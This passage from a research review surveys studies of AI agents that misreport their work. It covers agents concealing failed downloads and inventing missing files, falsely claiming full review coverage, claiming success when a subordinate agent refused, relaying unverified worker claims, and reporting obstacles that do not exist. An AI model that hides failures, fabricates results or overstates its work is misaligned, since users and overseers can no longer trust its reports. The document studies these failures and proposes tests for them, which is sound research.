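| Agent has no download tool | Doesn't report that the download failed | 72.0% | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (two models) |
| File to download doesn't exist | Doesn't report that the download failed | about 60% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |

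Guo and colleagues define deception as a report that indicates the task succeeded when the record of what the agent did indicates that it failed. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

Some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it were real. In 22% of the tasks with no download tool and about 45% of those where the file didn't exist, they did this without any hint that the document was invented. GPT-5 never hid the failure when the file didn't exist, which Guo and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training against deception. But when the reading tool was broken, it concealed the failure in 62.5% of tasks.

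The researchers then tried several remedies on three models with high rates: DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem promptly reduced false reports from 64% to 25%, 83% to 50% and 78% to 30%, respectively. (Guo and colleagues describe this as a test of the first two faults, but the starting rates match their main results only if they also included the tasks with a similarly named file.)

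Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to report a failure. Dropping this requirement reduced false reports from 88% to 48%, from 95% to 73%, and from 88% to 53%. Some of the original false reports may therefore be due more to the answer format than to a tendency to hide failure, which is a reason to test report templates separately.

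In the download tasks, the agent normally had a second task to do with the file. Without the second task, agents concealed the failed download less often (by 20, 14 and 2.5 points) but invented files as often or slightly more often. Removing hints about the file's contents made little difference.

### Reviews that agents could have finished

An agent can also fall short when nothing is broken. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked 12 recent models to carry out five reviews, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. Each review covered 100 to 519 files, which would all fit in the context of each proprietary model. Each model did each review 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of them, for a total of 1,140 runs.

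In 774 of these runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. The test was lenient, because a file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the context of the agent or of a worker it had created. Of the runs that passed this test, 17.8% still covered less than half of the lines.

The instructions asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their review, so a silent gap left part of the request unanswered. To judge disclosure, Smyth and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the final message, any saved report and a list of the files that the agent had and hadn't read. It sorted the incomplete runs into three groups:

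- In 409 runs (52.8%), the report explicitly claimed to have covered files that the agent had not read, without any qualification that excused the gap. Smyth and colleagues call this overclaiming.
- In 213 runs (27.5%), the report made no such claim but didn't disclose the gap.
- In 152 runs (19.6%), the report disclosed that the review was incomplete.

They call the first two groups misleading, and these made up between 59% (Claude Opus 5) and 96% (GPT-5.6 Luna) of each model's incomplete runs. The combined figure doesn't show that models mislead in different ways. All of Opus 5's misleading reports contained an explicit false claim, whereas Grok 4.6 did not mention the gap in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs and made a false claim in only 8.

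The rates also depend on the reviews, which Smyth and colleagues made demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the reviews mainly by testing Claude Opus.

Each collection contained between one and four planted defects, so the researchers could check what users would miss by trusting the report.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
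| Read part of every file | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Falsely claimed complete coverage | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Disclosed the gap | 367 of 478 (77%) |

Agents that overclaimed missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read part of every file. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 2% when they hadn't, so the misses depended mostly on what they read and weren't caused by the overclaiming itself. Agents that disclosed a gap missed defects at an even higher rate, partly because many of them were reviewing proofs, where defects were hardest to spot. But their users knew the review was incomplete and could have checked further.

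### When workers do the reading

Smyth and colleagues also ran the reviews with six of the models under two instructions, one to use workers for substantial parts of the reading and the other to do everything alone. With workers, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 50% to 70%. Among the incomplete reviews, however, the share that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%.

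A user would still have received fewer misleading reports with workers (183 of 600 runs, or 31%) than without them (276 of 600, or 46%), because incomplete reviews became much rarer. The reviews that remained incomplete may also have been the harder ones, so delegation didn't necessarily make agents less willing to admit a gap.

A lead agent may also have no evidence of a gap in a worker's work. If a worker skips 10 of 50 files but claims to have read them all, the lead can pass on the claim without seeing anything that contradicts it. Smyth and colleagues point out that Anthropic admits in its documentation for Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". They graded only what reached the user, so their experiment can't show how many of the false claims began with a worker.

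### A subordinate that refuses

A lead agent may have to report another agent's failure. Manager Coercion Bench, a 2026 test, gives a model an office task that depends on a worker called Atlas, which politely declines to do its part. The model can keep asking, and the test mainly measures how much the model pressures Atlas. It can also tell a human that the task is complete or, in some versions, that the task has failed.

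The researchers first tested two Claude models (Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6), DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3. When they removed the option to report failure, Grok and Gemini each claimed success in at least 20 of 30 conversations. The other four models never did, so a false claim wasn't the only way to end the conversation. With the option available, Grok made no false claims and Gemini made one in 30 conversations.

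Each version of the test had only 30 conversations per model, made up of ten tasks repeated three times. Even if all 30 were independent, 20 false claims would be consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 49% to 81%, and zero false claims with a rate of up to 11%. The data are convincing on the large effect of the failure option, but not on smaller differences between models.

Grok and Gemini falsely claimed success about two-thirds of the time when the instructions warned that they would lose the account if they failed. Without that warning, Gemini did so in only 5 of 30 conversations, while Grok's rate hardly changed. Gemini may therefore have been responding to the threat, but 30 conversations with one model can't establish that agents generally do.

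The models may have noticed that they were being tested. Only DeepSeek's reasoning was fully visible, and it showed signs of recognising a test in 10 of 30 conversations when DeepSeek acted as a manager and 4 of 30 when it acted as a coordinator of equal rank. Unlike Grok and Gemini, DeepSeek never falsely claimed success, so these conversations can't show whether awareness of being tested makes false reports more or less likely.

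### Reports of failure between agents

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system in which workers tell a lead agent whether they are finished, blocked, still working or facing an impossible task. A worker may claim to be finished when it isn't, or report an obstacle that doesn't exist, so the system checks the work directly, whatever the worker has reported.

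*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes agents reporting obstacles that did not exist. Lead agents sometimes told their users that a document was "not provided" when another agent had it and the lead had never asked for it. When one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to something, the rest of the team accepted this and stopped trying. Telling agents to admit more failures could make such errors more common, so a fair test would also include tasks that the agents can complete.

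An agent that leaves its own difficulties out of a report can affect what its supervisor does next. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated supervisor gave instructions after reading a coding agent's report. Revealing a fact that the report had omitted changed those instructions 18.9 percentage points more often than repeating a fact the supervisor already knew (95% interval 10.2 to 28.0). The experiment did not show that the new instructions made the final work more successful.

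*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that language models judging whether an agent had completed its task often treated a confident closing message as evidence that it had. Agents that falsely claim success tend to write such messages, so a lead agent that receives only the closing message may be easily misled.

### Not knowing, not mentioning and misstating

An agent may give a misleading report for at least three reasons: it doesn't know that it failed, it knows but doesn't mention it, or it states something that contradicts what it knows. "Know" here means that the information is in the agent's context and that the agent can use it. A firm instruction to be honest won't help an agent that hasn't noticed the failure.

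Individual runs suggest that agents sometimes fail to notice a problem, sometimes fail to mention it, and sometimes contradict what they found. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof to check, some runs restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. The model may not have noticed the fault in those runs. Grok 4.6 did not report that it had left files unread. This looks more like a failure to mention a problem, although the model may not have kept track of which files it had read. In one of Guo and colleagues' tasks, an agent searched for the dose of a drug, recorded "Dose found: None" and then, with that record in its context, gave the user a specific dose.

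Comparing a report with a log can show that the report is false, but not why. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that reruns the grading to confirm that a task failed before labelling a claim of success a lie. The paper states that this label doesn't imply that the agent knew the claim was false.

A better design would stop a run just before the agent writes its report, when the log already contains the failure, and make several copies of the run. One copy of the billing worker would write its normal report. Another would answer a direct question, such as "Did any sheet fail to open?" A third would answer the same question after learning that the lead had already seen the error message. The comparisons would work as follows:

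- If the agent can't answer the direct question correctly, it probably didn't know about the failure in any useful sense.
- If it answers correctly but its normal report doesn't mention the failure, it had the information and left it out.
- If it denies the failure only when the lead doesn't already know, the chance to mislead the lead seems to affect its answer.

Asking a question also changes the model's context, so a correct answer shows only that the information was available. The agent may not have considered it when writing the report. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, demonstrates the problem with a guessing game. He told models to choose one of ten options secretly, and when he later asked for their choice, their answers were spread across all ten. When he instead wrote a choice into the context, both models he tested recovered it in all 160 cases.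 The answers in the first version therefore couldn't have been reports of an earlier choice.

Shkolnikov also tried something close to the third copy. A model played a stock trader that had acted on an illegal tip, and he measured how strongly it favoured denying this to its manager. With a positively phrased question, the preference for denial was higher when the manager didn't already know about the tip, by 59 points for Gemma 4 and 25 for Qwen 3.6. With a negatively phrased question, the differences were only 8 and 1 points. What the recipient knows can therefore affect the answer, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the wording. The test concerned misconduct by an invented character, so it can't show why agents conceal unread files.

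Chance can also produce a false report, because models usually choose each word partly at random. In another test, Shkolnikov found that where the sampling settings made a false answer possible, about one sampled answer in five was false, even though the models favoured the true answer in most cases. Experimenters therefore have to run each copy many times.

### The missing test of unwelcome findings

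None of these experiments establishes that agents conceal failures because the recipient would not welcome the news. Reports of failure differ from reports of success in many other ways too. For example, they may not fit the requested format, or the agent may have seen fewer of them in training. To test whether agents conceal unwelcome news, an experiment would have to keep the finding the same and change only whether the recipient hopes to hear it. A search of recent preprints found no experiment that does this with language models.

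Some experiments come close to testing whether a model faithfully reports evidence against what it was asked to show. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models the same invented data on hospital prices. In some runs they asked the model to determine whether prices rose after a merger, and in others they told it, "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". Several of the most accurate models gave much smaller estimates of the rise under the second request. But each model did its own analysis, so it may have reached a different finding by choosing a different method, rather than misreporting what it found.

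Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, avoided this by giving a model finished results and asking it to explain them. When the results showed a real effect, the model misrepresented them in 29 of 30 responses if told to be brutally critical, and in none if asked for a balanced account. But the critical instruction told the model to look only for weaknesses, so the model may have misrepresented the results out of obedience rather than reluctance to disappoint. The model also didn't always slant its account in the requested direction. When told to look hard for a positive result in a study too small to settle the question, it reported too confidently that there was no effect.

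In a third experiment, reported in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), two agents correctly concluded that they couldn't complete an analysis. When the prompt instead pushed them to confirm the published findings, they invented results, using numbers from the paper to fill the gaps. That prompt discouraged them from reporting failure, but it also changed what they thought their task was.

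*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) gives a useful example of how to control the wording. An agent makes an accounting estimate and then receives a message objecting that it is too high or too low. The messages share one template and give no reasons, so they add no evidence. Only the sender's role and the direction of the objection change. When the researchers add an inducement, they compare it with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as a note that a meeting has moved to Thursday.

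The comparison suggested earlier, in which the billing records list either 340 or 460 customers against the presentation's 400, could be designed with the same care. One sentence in the lead's assignment to the worker would say that the lead hopes the count is high or hopes it is low, and the assignments would otherwise be identical. In every version, the lead would need an accurate count to value the company. If it matters whether the evidence is unwelcome, the worker should omit or soften 340 more often when the lead hopes for a high count, and 460 more often when the lead hopes for a low one. A general tendency to leave out low numbers, or to write less to one of the leads, wouldn't produce both differences.

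Such a test would need about 370 independent runs per version to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing an omission rate of 35% from one of 45%. With 30 runs per version, as in Manager Coercion Bench, the rates would have to differ by about 35 percentage points for the same chance of detection.

A second version could test whether agents report their own failures differently from those of other agents. The worker would find a log of a failed attempt to open a sheet, attributed either to the worker itself or to another agent. The lead would need the same information in both cases, so if the worker reported the other agent's failure more often, neither the importance of the failure nor the lead's hopes could explain the difference.

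## Studies of recorded agent runs

Researchers who study recorded runs use the log of each run, or trace, to work out what evidence an agent could have passed on. A trace records the agents' messages, their actions and the results. In an experiment with a planted contradiction, the researchers already know what the agent could have passed on. Researchers can find failures in traces that no experimenter thought to set up, but most of the traces below come from benchmark tasks that researchers ran themselves. Only one study draws on people's ordinary work.

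### From a log to a label

Researchers usually label a run by having a language model look for problems, quote the relevant passage and choose a label such as "premature consensus" from a fixed list. People then check some or all of the labels, and if they agree with the model often enough, the researchers count how often each label appears.

Labelling a finished run describes a failure but doesn't test what caused it. Suppose the log of the company sale shows that the billing worker read the count of 340 and left it out, and that the buyer then overpaid. A labeller could fairly record "evidence not shared". But the lead might have overlooked the figure even if the worker had passed it on, as leads usually did when Zhang and colleagues traced conflicting figures from different workers. To test whether the omission caused the overpayment, someone would have to restart the run at the handoff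 with the figure restored, as Chu did with false permissions.

### Evidence ignored in failed debates

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of typically three, five or seven agents debate questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and ethics, or write code together. In most tasks, each agent answered alone, then read the others' answers and explanations and could revise its own, for up to five rounds. Of 7,300 tasks, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and the researchers labelled the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. All the agents used open models, some very small, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

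A small OpenAI model summarised each failed debate and proposed several tags, each with supporting evidence. The researchers sorted the tags into six broad categories and a finer set of labels, and one debate could receive several. Three people annotated 200 of the debates. Before seeing the labels, they described the errors in their own words, and 93.4% of these errors fitted one of the fine labels. When they then used the list, their choices of fine labels overlapped by 0.73, where 1 means identical choices. The automatic labels scored 0.84 against the final human labels, where 1 is a perfect match.

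The label most relevant to faithful relay is "tool/evidence result ignored or not shared", which 300 debates received (9.3%). It covers both an agent that kept a result to itself and a group that disregarded a result it had seen, so the count doesn't separate failures to share evidence from failures to use it. A separate label for information that one agent held and didn't communicate clearly applied to only 29 debates. In 494 debates (15%), the agents didn't act on a useful correction, contradiction or warning that had appeared. In 153 (5%), the agents appeared to agree although a conflict remained unresolved.

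These counts suggest that groups more often disregarded contradictory evidence than failed to receive it. But in many of the debates, all the agents had the same material, so none had anything to withhold. Omissions are also harder to notice than ignored corrections, and the models that Fox and colleagues tested often missed them.

Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Problems with tools or evidence, the broad category that includes the 300 debates, appeared in 39% of successes and 38% of failures, so the category doesn't distinguish the two, although a narrower label within it might. The gap was much larger for failure to recover from a mistake, which appeared in 37% of successes and 94% of failures. Part of this gap comes from the definition, because a group fails to recover if it doesn't repair or preserve the better-supported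 answer, and a group that ends with the right answer has usually done so. The instructions also told the labelling model that the failed debates had failed, but didn't give it the outcome of the successful ones.

The study's better evidence about causes comes from comparisons in which the researchers changed the system but kept the questions the same. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, giving agents access to supporting documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, but it made correct minorities more likely to lose. With three agents, a correct minority prevailed over a wrong majority in 7.9% of debates and lost in 11.4%. With seven, it prevailed in 2.5% and lost in 17.7%. In Xie and colleagues' conference test, program chairs likewise sided with vague reviewers more often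 when there were more such reviewers.

Cemri and colleagues had published a broader taxonomy, MAST, in 2025, which sorts failures from seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 kinds.

### Where errors enter research reports

A deep research system searches the web and writes a long report with citations. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors in the reports of three such systems, using 20 questions for each. They started from sentences in the reports whose citations didn't support them. A language model compared each sentence with the material received by the agent that wrote it, usually the lead agent. If that agent had introduced an error, the trace stopped there. Otherwise, the trace moved back to the agent that had supplied the passage, and the model repeated the comparison.

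| System | Errors that entered at the lead | Errors that entered at other agents | Errors that were unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 85% | 15% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 53% | 47% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 100% | 0% | 95% |

The percentages are shares of the errors traced in each system, not of all sentences. Errors other than unsupported claims were citation problems. For example, the lead might accurately repeat a worker's claim but drop its source.

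In AI-Q, too, the lead introduced most of the unsupported claims, about 60, while the researcher agents introduced about 13. In MS-Agent, almost none of the lead's errors were unsupported claims, so nearly all such claims must have come from the worker that drafts the chapters. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, the lead often invented precise statistics and attributed them to sources that didn't contain them.

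The method tends to attribute errors to the lead because it stops at the last agent that made one. If a worker invents a claim and the lead then drops the claim's citation, the method attributes the error to the lead. AI-Q's researcher agents made mistakes in 70.8% of their sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the lead. Many of the workers' mistakes either never reached the report or weren't counted because the lead had added one of its own. The labels also matched the settled human labels for only 76% of 50 checked sentences.

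A lead can make a weak claim look well supported without changing its content. In one AI-Q run, a worker's note described how certain models can show which market variables they rely on, but gave no source. The lead put the idea into a sentence that ended with a citation to a journal article. Faithful relay can't correct an error that was already in the evidence. Hirsch and colleagues also describe a claim that a search component invented and two further agents passed on faithfully.

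Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, located errors by stage of work instead of by role. They ran 465 research tasks with three models from 2025 in two agent frameworks, for a total of 2,790 runs, and divided each run into stretches with a single purpose, such as searching or checking a source. Two language models flagged stretches as possibly harmful, and two human experts checked these against the full run. A stretch counted as harmful only if it introduced or relied on a mistaken, unsupported or premature judgement that affected the path to the answer. Failed searches and tentative guesses didn't count.

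At least one harmful stretch appeared in 1,890 runs (67.7%), including 36.9% of the runs that ended with the right answer. Searching was common, but its error rate was much lower than that of making a decision or writing the final answer. Gaps in the evidence were the most common fault, but runs with certain rarer faults, such as fixing on one answer too early, were more likely to fail.

Finding where an error began is hard to automate. The best method Wang and colleagues tested on 1,000 of these runs identified the first harmful stretch only 24.1% of the time. Hirsch and colleagues gave their model an easier task, because it only had to compare one sentence with one agent's input at a time.

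### A check that never ran

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, had an auditing agent inspect 100 traces from the MAST collection. One trace, from the bug-fixing system HyperAgent, shows in four steps how a lead agent can present a worker's prediction as a verified result. In HyperAgent, a planner directs the work and an executor runs the code.

1. The executor was due to run a check that would reproduce the bug and show whether a proposed fix worked. A required library was missing, so the check could not run.
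2. The executor reported to the planner that the library "still needed installation" and that the check could run afterwards. In the same message, it included the output it expected to see.
3. The planner read the expected output as the actual output.
4. The planner declared the fix verified.

The executor had disclosed the problem, so a rule requiring workers to admit failures would not have prevented this failure. The predicted output was misleading because it looked like the result the planner was waiting for. Anyone who read only the planner's conclusion would have had no reason to suspect that the check hadn't run.

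In another trace, a lead needed a count of edits made up to June 2023. A worker returned a total that included edits up to 2025, and the lead gave it as the answer without qualification. Here too, the worker's material contained evidence that the answer was wrong.

The auditing agent reported 29 problems across the 100 traces. Software confirmed that all its quotations were in the logs, so the agent didn't invent evidence, but it may have misread some passages.

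### What coding agents tell developers

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In one, a developer's program failed because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had added the code as it claimed, but when challenged, it found that the code discarded every command because each began with a comment.

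To find out what kinds of false claim agents make, Yang and colleagues collected cases in which a developer had challenged a report and the agent had admitted or corrected the error. They could classify 339 claims and sorted them into four categories:

- misreported observations
- misattributed evidence
- overstated task success
- faulty technical explanations

Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of the claims. That share probably reflects partly what developers notice, since they are more likely to object when a program still crashes than when a result is credited to the wrong test.

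To estimate how common such claims are, the researchers drew a separate random sample of sessions and compared one report from each with the record of the work before it. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be between about 33% and 42%. A claim counted as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established, so some of these claims may have been true. One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which is a weaker check than two people labelling independently.

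This is the only figure in the section that comes from a random sample of ordinary work. But the recipients were human developers and the claims concerned the agents' own work, so the figure doesn't measure how often a worker leaves contradictory evidence out of a report to a lead.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare them with the full record of the work. On 419 of the reports, it scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Because the detector needs the full record, a lead agent that receives only a worker's report could not use it.

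### Altered, missing and suppressed evidence

Ma and colleagues list 13 risks in systems where agents do office work, and three of them closely match the ways evidence is lost in the company sale. Evidence is altered if the billing worker writes that the company "may have" 340 customers and the lead reads that it has 340. Evidence is missing if the lead's material contains neither the count nor any sign that something was left out. An expert minority is suppressed if the billing worker argues for 340 from the invoices, the other workers prefer 400, and the final advice mentions neither the invoices nor the disagreement. The lead can't consider missing evidence, but a group that suppresses an expert has seen the expert's evidence and left it out of the record.

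Ma and colleagues tested only one way of altering evidence, which was to change how certain or official a statement sounded. They invented a meeting in which a finance manager personally leaned towards giving a customer an 18% discount. The pricing committee, which had to approve any discount, had not received the request. One agent summarised the transcript, and other agents then updated the customer database, wrote a sales forecast and drafted an email to the customer. They ran this 15 times with each of ten models.

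In 38 of the 150 runs (25.3%), the email to the customer misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. Rates for individual models ranged from 7% to 60%. Of the 146 first summaries, 137 (93.8%) misrepresented how tentative the manager's support was, but only 3 misstated whether anyone had made a decision. At the next step, the agent had to choose one of four statuses for a database entry, none of which meant "one manager is in favour", and 43 of 150 entries (28.7%) misstated whether anyone had made a decision. The agents relayed the details of what the discount covered almost unchanged. This pattern fits the prediction, based on March and Simon's concept of uncertainty absorption, that qualifications disappear before the claims they qualify.

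In another of their tests, a colleague blamed an outside supplier for a service failure, although records available to the reviewing agent showed an internal cause. The agent publicly blamed the supplier in 1.7% of runs when the colleague was an intern and in 20.0% when the colleague was a vice-president with power over the agent.

The agents' private assessments were also wrong more often under the vice-president, whereas the theory of yes men would suggest that they knew the truth and hid it. In a follow-up with 48 runs, private and public error rates were identical in every condition. Agents facing the vice-president had opened fewer records, so they seem mostly to have failed to look. The instructions may explain this, because they mentioned a career risk for opening a restricted record only when the accuser had power.

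### Why these figures don't give one rate

The table sets the figures from recorded runs and from EAIR's constructed office beside three from the earlier experiments.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Conflicting pairs that workers didn't report in full | 301 pairs the workers had read | 65% |
| Xie and colleagues | Claims without either limitation | 877 cited claims | 47% |
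| Smyth and colleagues | False claims of complete coverage | 774 incomplete reviews | 53% |
| Pitre and colleagues | Debates with evidence ignored or not shared | 3,211 failed debates | 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Runs with a harmful error of any kind | 2,790 research runs | 68% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with an unfaithful claim | 435 work reports | 37% |
| Ma and colleagues | Runs with a misleading email to the customer | 150 office runs | 25% |

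The 9% and the 65% are not directly comparable because they are shares of different sets of cases. Zhang and colleagues counted only cases in which workers had read both conflicting figures, so every case was an opportunity to report a conflict. Pitre and colleagues counted every failed debate, including those in which no agent had any evidence to share. If only a quarter of those debates offered such an opportunity, the rate among that quarter would be 37%.

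The count of 300 debates also includes only failures. Dividing it by all 7,300 tasks gives 4%, but this assumes that no successful debate ignored evidence, which is unlikely because the broader category appeared often among the successes. An error can also become less common while its share of failures grows. This happened with errors of consensus when agents had access to supporting documents, because far fewer debates failed.

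The measured rate of unfaithfulness is also higher when a study counts whole reports instead of individual claims. If each claim had a 5% chance of being unfaithful, independently of the others, a report with ten claims would have a 40% chance of containing at least one unfaithful claim. Agents could therefore report most individual facts correctly and still produce the 37% that Yang and colleagues found. That figure can't be compared directly with the 47% of cited claims that lost their limitations.

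The choice of denominator matters even within one study. Ma and colleagues scored only 100 final emails, because the sales agent could hold a message back. The 38 misleading emails are 25% of the runs but 38% of the emails, and the 38% figure is the relevant one for a customer who has received an email.

To get a rate comparable with the 65%, researchers would have to list the conflicts in the sources that workers read in ordinary runs before looking at any report, and then count how many the workers passed on.

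## Tests of instructions and message formats

An agent's instructions can change how much of a message it passes on. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critical review of simulations in which language models stand in for human groups, tested this by repeating an earlier relay chain experiment in three versions. In the original, from *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024), 15 agents passed on a text one after another. Their instructions were to use their own words but be as accurate as possible.

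### Chains with and without a request for accuracy

The researchers kept the request for accuracy in one set of chains, asked agents only to relay the message in a second, and asked them to be as inaccurate as possible in a third. Each set had 100 chains, five for each of 20 texts. Software scored how close each message was in meaning to the original text.

Without the request for accuracy, messages moved away from the original significantly faster. The difference between these chains and the deliberately inaccurate ones was not significant (p = 0.079), but a p-value that close to 0.05 doesn't show that the two behave alike. The score is also only a rough measure of lost evidence, because it can fall when agents add material as well as when they drop it, and the agents in the original experiment tended to make messages longer. All the chains used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, an OpenAI model from early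 2024, so the size of the effect may be quite different for current models.

The review's objection is that a chain with a request for accuracy shows how well a model follows instructions, but little about how rumours spread among people. The same result is encouraging for someone building a system of agents, because they write the instructions. But it means every chain experiment measures a model and an instruction together. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, for example, might have kept more of the news article if the instruction had asked for every detail instead of the "important parts".

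### Twelve facts in five formats

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) told each agent in a relay chain to pass on the complete handoff. Zeng used software to generate short task briefs, each containing twelve invented facts about a software migration, an incident or a shipment. A brief might name the person responsible for a job, give a budget and a deadline, and forbid one step. The first agent rewrote the brief in an assigned format, and five more agents then rewrote the message in turn.

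Zeng compared five formats:

- free prose
- prose with a precision instruction, which told agents to convey every fact and to keep numbers, names and codes word for word
- JSON, a common format for structured data, with six fixed headings (title, people, quantities, constraints, dependencies and prohibitions)
- triples, in which each line gives a subject, a relation and an object
- key-value lines, in which each fact gets a label of its own, such as "budget_usd: 40000"

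Software had generated the facts, so Zeng knew exactly what each message should contain. For the main measure, question recall, a model read only the latest message and answered twelve questions, and a program compared its answers with the original facts. For the second measure, string recall, a program searched the message for the exact wording of each fact. String recall doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but it counts harmless rewording as a loss, since "schema_rollback: no" can mean the same as "do not roll back the schema" without containing those words. String recall can also miss a real error, because a message that swaps the owner and the reviewer still contains both names.

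With DeepSeek-v4-flash, a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six handoffs in every format, as measured by question recall. With the precision instruction, all of the facts survived across 100 briefs, and messages averaged 143 tokens, compared with 194 for JSON. Key-value lines did worst, but all of their 2.7% loss occurred at the first handoff. Only free prose kept declining, by 0.4 points over the whole chain.

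Zeng also gave the agents an extra task on 60 briefs: explaining which item was most urgent before passing the brief on. The agents wrote 24% to 53% more text, but any change in recall was smaller than 2 points. Zeng didn't repeat this test with a weak model, which had much more room to get worse.

### Why JSON started badly and drifted least

The weak model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Its final question recall on 50 briefs ranged from 61% with triples to 82% with the precision instruction. Zeng split this loss into two parts. Facts missing after the first handoff were lost when an agent converted the brief into the assigned format. Any further loss by the sixth handoff is drift, which comes from rewriting messages already in that format.

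The table shows the weak model's string recall.

| Format | After one handoff | After six handoffs | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision instruction | 94.7% | 81.5% | 13.2 points |
| JSON | 84.2% | 80.0% | 4.2 points |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 16.6 points |
| Triples | 83.0% | 64.5% | 18.5 points |
| Key-value lines | 72.5% | 59.3% | 13.2 points |

Question recall followed a similar pattern. It started lower with JSON than with the precision instruction (80% compared with 96%), but then drifted less (4.7 points compared with 14.5).

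JSON probably does badly at first because a small model has difficulty sorting a paragraph of prose under fixed headings. The model lost content even though 99% of its messages were valid JSON. Once the facts are under their headings, the next agent can copy them without deciding again how to arrange the message.

The results for key-value lines count against the explanation that JSON drifts less because it loses the most fragile facts at the first handoff. Their question recall after that handoff was about as low as JSON's (77% against 80%), but they then drifted three times as far. Structure alone isn't enough either, since triples drifted about as much as free prose. Zeng suggests that the fixed set of headings explains JSON's lower drift, but can't rule out that the model had seen more JSON in training.

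The better format depends on the length of the chain. After the first handoff, the weak model kept on average about 97% of the remaining facts at each step with the precision instruction, and about 99% with JSON. If those rates continued, JSON would overtake the precision instruction after nine or ten handoffs. Zeng measured only six handoffs, and the precision instruction was still ahead by 6 points at the end, a lead that could be due to chance. Since many deployed systems have only one or two handoffs, a sentence asking for every fact looks like the better choice for them. Zeng also proposes having a strong model write the JSON once and weaker models pass it on, but hasn't tested this.

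The comparison uses two models that differ in maker, size and the software that ran them, so it can't show how strong a model has to be before the format stops mattering. It also understates the effect a request for completeness can have, because the agents writing free prose also had an instruction to pass on the complete handoff. Zeng's comparison therefore shows only what the extra precision adds.

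### A wrong name that stayed wrong

Zeng then tested whether any format would help a chain recover from an error. After the third handoff, a program replaced the name of the person responsible with a plausible name that appeared nowhere in the brief. In one chain, Felix Okafor became Hassan Petrov. The chain then continued for three more handoffs in two versions, one with the right name and one with the wrong name. Zeng ran this test only with the weak model. The test required the right name to have survived the first three handoffs, as it had in 164 of 200 chains.

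The wrong name was still in the final message in 83% of chains with key-value lines, 97% with JSON and 100% with the precision instruction. In the untouched versions, the right name reached the final message at almost the same rates (86% to 100%). The agents copied the name they received, whether it was right or wrong. The error didn't noticeably damage the other eleven facts, although a loss of up to 13 points can't be ruled out for free prose.

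No agent could have corrected the name, because nothing else in the message conflicted with it. Stricter formats help agents copy reports accurately, including any errors in them. If the billing worker in the company sale mistakenly writes 430 customers instead of 340, a precision instruction will help the wrong number reach the buyer. To catch the mistake, an agent would need the billing records, a second report or a conflicting detail in the message, such as a breakdown into 200 dental practices and 140 other customers, which add up to 340. Zeng didn't test errors of that kind, so it is unknown whether agents in a chain would notice them.

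### A template for reporting failure

Message formats can also prompt an agent to include information it might otherwise leave out. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a report template they call an evidence contract, which has four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. If the billing worker couldn't open the last sheet, it would enter "partly complete" under status, list the sheets it had read under evidence, name the unopened sheet under limitation, and perhaps suggest, under next action, asking the seller for a new copy.

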